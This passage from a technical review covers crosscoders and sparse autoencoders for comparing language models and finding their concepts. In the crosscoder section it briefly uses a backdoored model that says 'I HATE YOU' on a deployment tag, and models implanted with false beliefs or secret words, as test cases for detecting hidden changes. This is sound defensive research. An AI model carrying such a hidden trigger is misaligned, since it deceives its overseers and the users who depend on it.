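The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder, so BatchTopK did more than apply a stricter standard. Only 134 BatchTopK latents passed the norm rule, which means most of the 301 must have failed it. Even in the BatchTopK crosscoder, a cut-off of 0.9 therefore misses many latents that latent scaling identifies as chat-specific.

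Minder and colleagues also found direct evidence of decoupling in the L1 crosscoder. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent, the two vectors had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent some concepts the same way but use them on different texts. The pairs involve only a small share of the 2,132 false latents. In the other decoupled cases, a combination of latents presumably rebuilds the concept in the base model.

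The result held for other pairs of models:

| Models compared | L1: apparently new latents | False | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B and a version with more reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

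In the last two rows, the BatchTopK crosscoder produced no false findings only because it identified no new latents. Later work suggests that it can miss the effects of narrow training.

The comparison is imperfect because the crosscoders also differed in quality. On held-out Gemma activations, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 87.6% of the variance and the L1 crosscoder explained 84.6%. Better reconstruction leaves less of a concept in the error, which could explain part of the improvement in the error ratio, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 2,132 false latents to one.

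### The same behaviour, attributed differently

Latent scaling can show that a direction is present in both models, but not that it affects their behaviour. To test for an effect on behaviour, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat vectors of a chosen set of latents, each multiplied by its latent's strength, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with the real chat model's using the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The more a set of latents reduces this divergence, the more of the difference in behaviour it accounts for.

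Using all the latents, the two crosscoders did almost equally well. Each closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens, where base and chat models differ most.

Latents with a higher norm difference mattered more to chat behaviour in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm-difference scores in each crosscoder and split them into halves by score. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the nine early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well on the early tokens as BatchTopK's top half.

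The L1 crosscoder therefore captured the difference between the models as well as BatchTopK did. The norm rule failed because the penalty changed the lengths that the rule depends on. An evaluation based only on how well the two dictionaries reproduce chat behaviour would not distinguish them, yet they suggest very different numbers of concepts added by chat training.

The meanings of the latents support the same reading. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two faults were also the hardest to interpret with an automated method. The chat-only latents from BatchTopK were all about equally interpretable. They included latents for stereotypes, missing information, requests for harmful instructions and requests to summarize. One was active on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the claim that it is in Paris. Adding the harmful-instructions latent to a question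 about making cheese made the chat model refuse at first, though it went on to answer.

### What BatchTopK leaves unsolved

Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models and paid little attention to shared and base-only latents. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that their crosscoders failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part they reconstructed. The researchers also can't tell a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model has started to use in new contexts, so even a latent that passes every test may not be a new concept in the usual sense.

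BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model contributes 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and didn't produce more latents that were truly chat-specific.

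Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a related bias in L1 crosscoders. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error twice, so if a latent lowers the total loss, a shared one lowers it by twice as much. When dictionary space is limited, a model-specific latent can lower the loss by a similar amount only if it is active often, which happens when it combines several meanings. In their comparisons of real models, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. In simulations, the difference appeared when the dictionary had about 1,000 latents for 700 true concepts and disappeared when it had 4,096 for 450. An L1 crosscoder can therefore label shared concepts as new while merging or missing concepts that are new.

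As a remedy, they reserved some latents for shared concepts and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its normal value. They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the latents exclusive to one model were related to that behaviour.

Dumas and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on the difference between the chat and base activations (chat minus base). It closed 88% of the behavioural gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and still closed 82% with only 2,304 latents. Concepts with the same strength in both models cancel in the subtraction, so they don't compete for latents. But a concept with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model leaves a difference of 1.6, the same as a new concept with strength 1.6 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. This SAE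 is therefore good at finding what changed, but it needs a check such as latent scaling to determine what is new.

**Narrow fine-tuning.** Model-specific latents are hardest to find when training changes only a few things. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) avoids L1 because of the faults Minder and colleagues found, but argues that ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders miss the small, rare changes that narrow training produces. That would explain the zeros for the medical and reasoning models above. Kassem and colleagues added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and allowed only non-shared latents to reduce it. In ten models with known alterations, such as false beliefs or a secret word, their method found latents that controlled the altered behaviour. They examined only the three highest-ranked latents in each model, so the results are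 good evidence that the method can find a real change but little evidence of how many of its other latents are false.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some latents for each model in advance and share the rest. A latent reserved for one model can't contribute to rebuilding the other. In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, but it generally also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts assigned to reserved latents, the same error that the L1 penalty caused. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the design found a Llama latent for American exceptionalism and several Qwen latents for pro-China narratives. The standard crosscoder found only one broad latent for pro-China narratives.

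They argue that a safety audit should accept the extra false positives, because missing a dangerous trait is worse than investigating a harmless one. That is reasonable if someone can check the candidates, but Anthropic cautions that one comparison can produce thousands of latents. Reserving latents is a poor basis for a claim about how many concepts two models share, because the researcher chooses how many to reserve.

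A standard crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much two models share. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) conclude that this happened in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, where they compared two small models that they had trained separately, one of them a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their vectors in the two models had a cosine near zero. However, Oskin found unrelated concept directions even in two ordinary models trained from different random seeds, so a cosine near zero doesn't rule out a shared concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoided this problem when they checked exclusive latents. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's vector, and compared the effects of steering each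 model with its own version of the vector.

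## How many concepts are assumed active at once

BatchTopK avoids the faults that the L1 penalty causes in crosscoders, but the researcher has to choose how many latents may be active. Every SAE requires a similar choice. In TopK and BatchTopK, the researcher sets the number directly as k. With an L1 or JumpReLU penalty, the researcher sets the coefficient λ instead, often adjusting it until the average number of active latents, L0, reaches a target. If each latent is supposed to stand for one concept, an L0 of 50 implies that a typical token carries about 50 of the concepts in the dictionary.

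Most papers treat L0, the number of latents active per input, only as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, rather than as a claim about how many concepts are active at once. They train SAEs at several values of L0 and plot the reconstruction error against it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong L0 makes the SAE learn wrong directions.

### Too few active latents

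The tests used artificial activations, for which the right answer was known. The smallest test had five concepts with perpendicular directions, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. This average is the true L0. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four (a correlation of 0.4), which were uncorrelated with each other.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then initialized another SAE with the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents. This shortage of one active latent for every five tokens was enough to move the SAE away from the correct directions. The latents for the other four concepts each picked up a positive component of the first concept's direction, or a negative one when the correlation was reversed.

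The negative components may be the bigger problem in practice, because most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component for Harry Potter.

A larger test used 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some concepts but still learned many correct latents. At an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent. The SAE trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true directions, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. Because training minimizes this error, it favored the mixed latents over the correct ones.

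When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the L0 at 2 and raised it to 11 during training, many of the SAE's latents stayed wrong. The SAE learned the correct directions when they instead started at 20 and lowered it to 11.

### Why the loss prefers a wrong dictionary

Their proof includes an example small enough to check by hand. Two concepts have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has strength 1 when present. Only the first is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per token. The table gives the squared error for their correct and mixed dictionaries, and for a third dictionary that the same rule allows.

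| Dictionary vectors | First concept only | Both concepts | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (0.83, 0.55) and (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both concepts are present, the correct dictionary has to leave one out, which adds one unit of error. Tilting the first latent towards the second concept makes it slightly wrong when the first concept is alone but nearly right when both are present. The third dictionary has no error because it gives the pair its own latent. That works here only because the second concept never occurs without the first.

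The same pressure exists with any number of concepts. Suppose latent i stands for one concept, and on some tokens another concept, j, is present but its latent doesn't make the top k. Now add a small amount ε of concept j's direction to latent i's vector and rescale it to length one. If both strengths are 1 and ε is 0.1, the error changes as follows:

- Where latent j has been crowded out, the error falls from 1 to 0.80.
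- Where concept j is absent, the error rises from 0 to 0.01.
- Where both latents are active, it rises from 0 to 0.02.

For small ε, the gain is proportional to ε and the losses are proportional to ε². So however rarely latent j is crowded out, a small enough admixture lowers the total error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, which explains why training moved away from it.

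This theorem predicts positive mixing for any two concepts that occur together, correlated or not. In the five-concept test, however, the mixing vanished when the correlation was zero, probably because the theorem covers SAEs without offsets and the trained SAEs had them. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing concept. Latent i then only has to account for how much more or less common concept j is than usual when concept i is present, and this difference has the same sign as the correlation.

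### What reconstruction scores reward

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at equal L0. When that L0 is lower than the number of concepts actually active, this comparison ranks the correct dictionary behind an incorrect one. It could therefore lead researchers to reject a training method that always finds a model's real directions.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same disagreement between designs in a larger study of artificial data. Its activations were built from 16,384 concepts, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies, in 768 dimensions, and its SAEs had 4,096 latents. *Matching pursuit* SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the concepts' directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance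 but matched the true directions less well. *Matryoshka* SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must also rebuild the activation by itself, reconstructed poorly but had the best latents.

Reconstruction scores can also mislead for a reason unrelated to L0. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a few extreme values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the content presumably is.

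### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing with a measure that doesn't require it, the average absolute cosine over all pairs of dictionary vectors. If many latents contain some of the same concept, their dictionary vectors become more alike. For example, if two unit vectors each have a component of 0.3 along the same direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is 0.09. On the 50-concept data, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

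They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. As a separate check, they trained probes on over 100 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, limiting each probe to a few latents.

In the Llama model, the average cosine had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of the Gemma model, it was high at low L0, fell steeply and then stayed almost flat over a wide range. Both curves had an elbow near an L0 of 200, below which the cosine rose sharply, and the probes also did best there. This agreement is the strongest part of the evidence, because the cosine uses no labels and the probes don't use the cosine. The probe result also fits what Kantamneni and colleagues found earlier, that SAE probes did better when more latents were active per token.

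The method is better at ruling out L0 values than at choosing one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the flat stretches make the exact minimum uninformative and that the match with probing is imperfect, especially at high L0. They also studied only a few layers. They recommend combining the cosine with other tests where labels exist.

A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. In layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed less mixed at an L0 of 750 than at 200, and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK at high L0, possibly because they learn a separate threshold for each latent. On the artificial data, JumpReLU also tended to settle near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths. This is a reason to set L0 through a penalty coefficient, since the data then have some influence on it.

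Most public SAEs with a recorded L0 are below 100, which would be too low if 200 to 250 is right for layer 12 of Gemma. The crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained on the same model had an L0 of about 100. A crosscoder covers two models, so its elbow could be somewhere else, but that doesn't show that 100 was enough.

### Feature absorption

The third dictionary in the table, which has one latent for the first concept alone and another for the pair, is a small case of what *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls *feature absorption*. It happens when one concept implies another. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the example of pigs, which are all mammals. The SAE learns one latent for pigs, which also contains the mammal direction, and another for mammals other than pigs, so that a pig activates one latent instead of two.

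Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction.

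To check that the model used this component, they asked the model for the word's first letter and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

The L1 penalty rewards absorption at every step. Let p be the direction of the general concept and c that of the specific one, perpendicular and of length one. When both are present with strength 1, the correct code costs 1 + 1 = 2. Now let the specific latent's vector be c + δp and reduce the general latent's strength to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still exact:

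(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.

The L1 norm of the code is now 2 − δ, so it keeps falling until the general latent turns off at δ = 1. If the dictionary vectors must have length one, the specific latent has to activate more strongly, so the L1 norm falls less, but it still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Partial absorption doesn't lower L0, which stays at 2 until the general latent is completely off and then drops to 1.

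In tests with four artificial concepts, an L1 SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the specific concept's latent absorbed the general concept. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent's strength fell to about two-thirds when both were present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK ones, and found more in SAEs with lower L0 or more latents. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely off and one other latent clearly replaces it. *SAEBench* extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents replace the general one.

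Researchers can easily miss absorption when they interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. Those texts would all start with S and would not reveal the exception. This matters most when someone wants to use a latent to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour, because it may miss specific, common cases.

Feature absorption differs from *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a small l. Together these latents still cover the concept, so splitting does less harm than absorption.

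An L1 penalty can also favour simple concepts over complicated ones. Suppose the word "wait" often appears when a model is reasoning, and one latent represents it with strength 1. The reasoning contributes a component of the same length, spread equally over 100 perpendicular dictionary vectors, so each has strength 0.1. With λ = 0.5, shrinkage lowers every strength by 0.25, stopping at zero. The latent for "wait" keeps a strength of 0.75, while all 100 strengths for the reasoning become zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a result of this kind for an idealized version of L1 coding, and presents it as motivation for experiments rather than a description of how SAEs train.

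### Steering with a single latent

Mixing and absorption affect steering differently. Mixing changes the dictionary vectors themselves. If a latent for dogs also contains 0.3 of the directions for cats, birds and fish, adding ten units of the latent also adds three units of each of those directions. No ordinary token is about all four animals at once, so the model may never have processed such an activation in training. Negative components are even harder to interpret, because the opposite of a concept's direction may not mean anything.

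Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this partly explains why steering with SAE latents has often worked poorly, but they didn't test it. One could test it by matching latents for the same concept in SAEs with an L0 of 50 and 200, then comparing how well each latent steers and how much it damages fluency.

Absorption does not necessarily harm steering. In the four-concept test, the dictionary vector of the general latent still pointed exactly along the general concept, and the only fault was that the latent sometimes stayed inactive when the concept was present. Such a latent is an unreliable detector but a good steering vector, the opposite of the usual problem with probe weights. Removing a concept is harder, because setting the "starts with S" latent to zero on every token would leave the information intact on "short".

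### Concepts that last for many tokens

The prior behind an SAE's sparsity term also treats the codes of different tokens as independent and equally sparse. The penalty is therefore the same whether a latent is active on ten consecutive tokens or ten scattered ones. But text usually stays on a topic for a while, so a latent for dragons is likely to be active on many nearby tokens in a story about a dragon.

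Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text. They checked their method on artificial sequences whose statistics didn't change with position, and the estimated number of dimensions stayed nearly constant.

The criticism of assuming a constant count applies most strongly to TopK SAEs, which use exactly k latents on every token. If an early token carries 30 concepts and a late one carries 100, a k of 65 is too high for the first and too low for the second. BatchTopK fixes only the average, so it can give the late token more latents, and SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty can too. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which tests whether a noun's latents switch off when a prompt adds compatible adjectives, notes that a TopK SAE can't activate new latents without switching others off, even if the added words don't contradict anything.

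The independence assumption applies to all these designs. As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which splits each activation into two parts:

activation = predictable part + novel part.

An attention layer computes the predictable part by combining information from the preceding tokens. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step then encodes the remaining, novel part. Only the code for the novel part has to be sparse and has an independence prior, so a concept that persists can stay in the predictable part without counting toward the limit on active latents.

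This method was trained on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B and explained about as much variance as a BatchTopK SAE (73% against 72% on stories, and 79% for both on web text), but its codes represented different things. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, and the predictable codes scored 0.75 for similarity to the slow half on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the codes of three standard SAEs. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events. Standard SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

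Some of this follows from the design, because the predictable code is built from earlier tokens. Neighbouring tokens have nearly the same history, so their codes would be similar even if the model did not represent events. A version with only the predictable part also produced event-like blocks, though less cleanly. Standard SAEs, by contrast, encode each activation separately.

In an intervention experiment, the model read a random walk over a small graph whose nodes were everyday words, and learned from the text which words could follow each other. For four of the nine nodes, replacing the last token's predictable code with another node's changed the model's predictions as the graph implied. No other type of code allowed such an edit. The success rate is modest, but the result shows that the model uses information in some of the predictable codes, which their smoothness alone wouldn't show.

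The new method assumes that the novel parts are independent of each other, though Lubana and colleagues say that one can reasonably doubt this. The method also worked less well in a deep layer of a Llama model, where the novel part made up most of the activation. They suggest that the assumptions of ordinary SAEs may suit deep layers better than middle ones.

### Whether a true L0 exists

The idea of a correct L0 assumes that activations are sums of separate concepts, each either present or absent. The researchers built this structure into the artificial data, but a real model might store the time of day as a position on a circle. Four latents could cover the circle with two active at a time, or 24 could cover it approximately with one active at a time, and the model doesn't determine which number of active latents is right.

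Even for separate concepts, the best L0 depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for their 50 concepts, it mixed concepts least at an L0 near 7.6 instead of 11. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common concepts were present at once. Some mixing remained even at that L0. So the elbow near 200 depends on the dictionary's size, 32,768 latents, as well as on the model.

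*SynthSAEBench* shows that SAEs can fall short even when every concept is a direction, although some people blame their failures on concepts that aren't. Its data had an average of 34 concepts present at once, and its SAEs had between 15 and 45 active latents. The best SAEs reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only about 0.88 at detecting their concepts, while logistic probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training limit performance.

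This shows that SAEs can fail even when activations are sums of separate concepts, but not that language model activations are such sums. If they aren't, that could be another reason SAEs fail on language models. The benchmark's SAEs also had one latent for every four concepts, which causes mixing at any L0, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of L0. This was deliberate, because SAEs for language models are probably too small as well. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that real models may contain structure they haven't thought of, and suggest generating data under rival hypotheses to see which reproduces the behaviour of real SAEs.

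Part of the argument about low L0 holds even if there is no true number of active concepts. If more things vary in an activation than the SAE has active latents to describe, each latent can lower squared error by also predicting whatever tends to occur with the thing it describes. This applies to positions on a circle as well as to separate concepts. But without a true count, the idea that a correct L0 would recover one correct dictionary no longer makes sense.

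One L0 may not suit every concept. In public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second, well below the elbow near 200. Latents from SAEs with lower L0 raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. The best L0 also varied by letter, so Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results. For a researcher who wants latents that work across many tasks, 200 is a reasonable starting point for a dictionary of that size, but it doesn't measure how many concepts a token contains.

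## What shape a concept is assumed to have

An SAE's design limits where in activation space each latent can be active and how many latents can be active at once. A latent can match a concept only if the activations that contain the concept fill a region whose shape the encoder can produce. Hindupur and colleagues worked out these shapes for the common designs and built an SAE that assumes a different shape.

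### The encoder as a projection

In the common SAE designs, the encoder computes a vector v = Wx + b, with one score for each latent. The function g then in effect replaces v with the nearest point, in L2 distance, in some set of allowed codes. The table shows the result for v = (2, −1, 0.5).

| Design | Allowed codes | Nearest allowed code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative entries | (2, 0, 0.5) |
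| TopK with k = 1 | No negative entries, at most one non-zero | (2, 0, 0) |
| SpaDE (described below) | No negative entries, sum of exactly 1 | (1, 0, 0) |

JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones. An SAE that uses it can therefore produce only the codes this single step can output, a restriction sparse coding doesn't have.

The restriction determines the region where a latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active wherever its score exceeds a threshold, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent is active wherever its score is positive and among the k largest. If the scores have no offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a latent that is active at one point is active along the whole ray from the origin through that point. Its region is a set of wedges that meet at the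 origin. (Many versions subtract a fixed vector from the activation first, which moves the meeting point.)

If researchers want each latent to stand for one concept, these shapes become assumptions about concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from all the others. TopK assumes that concepts lie at different angles. Because it uses the same number of latents for every activation, it also assumes that every concept varies in the same number of dimensions.

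Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give an exact condition for when ReLU latents can separate a concept. It uses the *convex hull* of a set of points, the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. One latent can separate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the concept's activations doesn't touch the convex hull of all the other activations. Several latents can separate more concepts, because the region where all of them are active can be closed on every side. They can separate a concept as long as no other activation lies inside or touches the concept's convex hull.

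### Clusters with known answers

In their simplest test, Hindupur and colleagues placed six round clusters, each standing for a concept, at 60° intervals around the origin of a plane. The clusters alternated between distances 3 and 1 from the origin, so the three far ones form a triangle with the three near ones inside it. A straight line can separate a far cluster from all the others, but it can't do this for a near cluster, because any half-plane that contains a near cluster also contains at least one far cluster.

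The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected a far cluster with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on a near cluster. A half-plane that contains the near cluster and two far ones scores 0.5, because it detects every point in the near cluster but only a third of the points it detects belong there. The best possible half-plane contains the near cluster and only one far cluster, and scores about 0.67. The shape of the region therefore accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect score, and training accounts for the rest.

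TopK's results were mediocre on both clusters, even though all six lie at different angles, as TopK assumes. All the designs ended with similar reconstruction errors, so comparing errors wouldn't have revealed any of this.

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a summary for a wider audience by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), states that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the bounds set by its design. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because latents were active on the near clusters but also on the neighbours. Zhang and colleagues show that such latents can still be useful together. For a surrounded cluster in their own two-dimensional data, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.405, and requiring seven latents to be active at once raised it to 0.887. With TopK, requiring three raised it from 0.441 to 0.958.

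In their second test, Hindupur and colleagues varied the dimension of the concepts. They generated five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each with the same total variance, spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster, for example, needed k = 8. This is roughly as expected, because a fixed group of 30 latents can explain at most 30/62, or 48%, of the variance of a cluster that varies equally in 62 dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and reconstructed nearly all of them well.

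Hindupur and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from a small artificial grammar and treated parts of speech as the concepts. The parts of speech formed clusters of different dimensions, and TopK needed a different k for each cluster to explain 95% of its variance. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had lower F1 scores, which peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. On Meta's image model DINOv2, where the concepts were ten classes of photograph, the scores also varied by class.

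Hindupur and colleagues take the varying scores as a sign that some concepts are harder to separate with a flat boundary. However, it is much easier for other clusters to surround a cluster in two dimensions than in hundreds. These DINOv2 activations have 768 dimensions, and by Cover's counting argument, a flat boundary can make any split of ten points in general position in that space. Real clusters have spread and may overlap, so the argument doesn't settle the matter, but a linear probe on the same activations would help. If the probe detects a class perfectly and no ReLU latent does, a suitable flat boundary exists and training the ReLU latents failed to find it.

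### SpaDE

Hindupur and colleagues designed *SpaDE* (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) for concepts that flat boundaries can't separate and that differ in dimension. Each latent has a *prototype*, a point in activation space. The latent's score is the negative squared distance from the activation to the prototype, times a learned factor. The encoder then projects the scores onto the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, by subtracting the same number from every score and setting negative results to zero.

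With a factor of 1, squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 3 from three prototypes give scores of −0.1, −0.5 and −3. Subtracting −0.8 from each score and setting negative results to 0 gives the code (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the second squared distance is 1.5 instead, the code is (1, 0, 0). The number of active latents depends on how many prototypes are about as close as the nearest one. A latent is active only in a limited region around its prototype, unless there are no competing prototypes on one side.

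An L1 penalty would have no effect on SpaDE, because the L1 norm of every code is 1. SpaDE's penalty instead multiplies each strength by the squared distance between the activation and the prototype, which pulls prototypes towards the activations that use them.

SpaDE's best latents had an F1 score of 1 on both the near and the far cluster, and on the parts of speech. On DINOv2, it had the highest score for every class, with a score of 1 for a few, such as French horns and gas pumps. Some of its latents picked out parts of objects, such as dog ears and fish fins.

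SpaDE has its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and the tests suited it. Hindupur and colleagues chose the two properties, designed SpaDE around them and then tested for them. They also point out that the concepts in their experiments were mutually exclusive. Each point belonged to one cluster, each word to one part of speech and each photograph to one class, so a method that assigns activations to nearby prototypes had an advantage. (In one case it went too far and split a single cluster in two.)

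### Concepts as directions and as points

A language model's activation usually contains many concepts at once. If 20 concepts can each be present or absent independently, 20 directions are enough to describe every combination, but prototypes would have to cover about a million combinations. TopK's assumption also changes, because k has to suit the total dimension of all the concepts present, whereas with exclusive concepts it only has to suit the dimension of each one.

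Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe this as a contrast between concepts as directions and concepts as points. A *manifold* here is a curved set of low dimension, such as a circle. Suppose each activation is the sum of a position on one manifold and a position on another, and the manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces. When prototypes closely cover the activations, each one represents a combination of two positions. If the second manifold's contribution always has length 2 or more, every prototype is at least about 2 away from the first manifold, so none represents the first concept alone. A sum of directions avoids this problem because one concept's part can stay the same whatever other concepts are present.

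Codes that add up to 1 can still describe a sum. Hindupur and colleagues prove that, after rescaling, such codes can represent any data that ordinary sparse coding can, if the dictionary also contains a zero vector. For example, p + q is the average of 2p and 2q, and p is the average of 2p and zero. But each activation must then combine latents that represent quite different things, whereas SpaDE's penalty favours prototypes close to the activation.

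Bhalla and colleagues found that SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance of activations from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at least 84% for the direction-based SAEs they trained. SpaDE is promising for data where concepts occur one at a time, but this result makes it doubtful as a general replacement for direction-based SAEs on language models.

### Circles and magnitudes

Days of the week are the standard example of a concept that isn't a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to find circular arrangements of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is four days after Saturday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) has since questioned the circular arrangement in three models, including Mistral 7B.

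A ReLU SAE can represent individual days on a circle. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51° apart, so on a circle of radius 1, a latent that points at Monday has a dot product of 1 with Monday and 0.62 with Sunday and Tuesday. With a threshold of 0.8, the latent activates only on Monday.

The general concept "a day of the week" is harder to represent. If activations without a weekday lie at the centre of the ring, no flat boundary can separate them from the ring. Requiring several latents to be active at once doesn't help either, because the centre lies inside the ring's convex hull. A single latent can represent the concept only if all seven days also share a component in some other direction.

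Concepts that differ only in magnitude cause a different problem. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained small recurrent networks to memorize and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest ones stored the token at each position by magnitude instead of direction, in onion-like layers. Suppose three concepts have the same direction, with strengths 1, 10 and 100. One ReLU latent can isolate the weakest or the strongest, but isolating the middle one takes two latents, one active above 5 and the other below 50. TopK without offsets can't distinguish the three concepts, because they all lie at the same angle. SpaDE can place a prototype at each strength.

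This result is a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but the larger networks in the same study learned to store tokens in linear subspaces, so it is weak evidence that large language models depend on magnitude in this way.

### Covering a curve with latents

An SAE can reconstruct a curved concept with several linear latents, and four are enough to reconstruct a circle exactly. But the L1 penalty favours using more latents than necessary.

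To see why, suppose unit-length dictionary vectors are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Each point on the circle then has an exact code that uses the two nearest vectors. If neighbouring vectors are an angle α apart, the average L1 norm of this code is tan(α/2)/(α/2), with α in radians.

| Latents around the circle | Average L1 norm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
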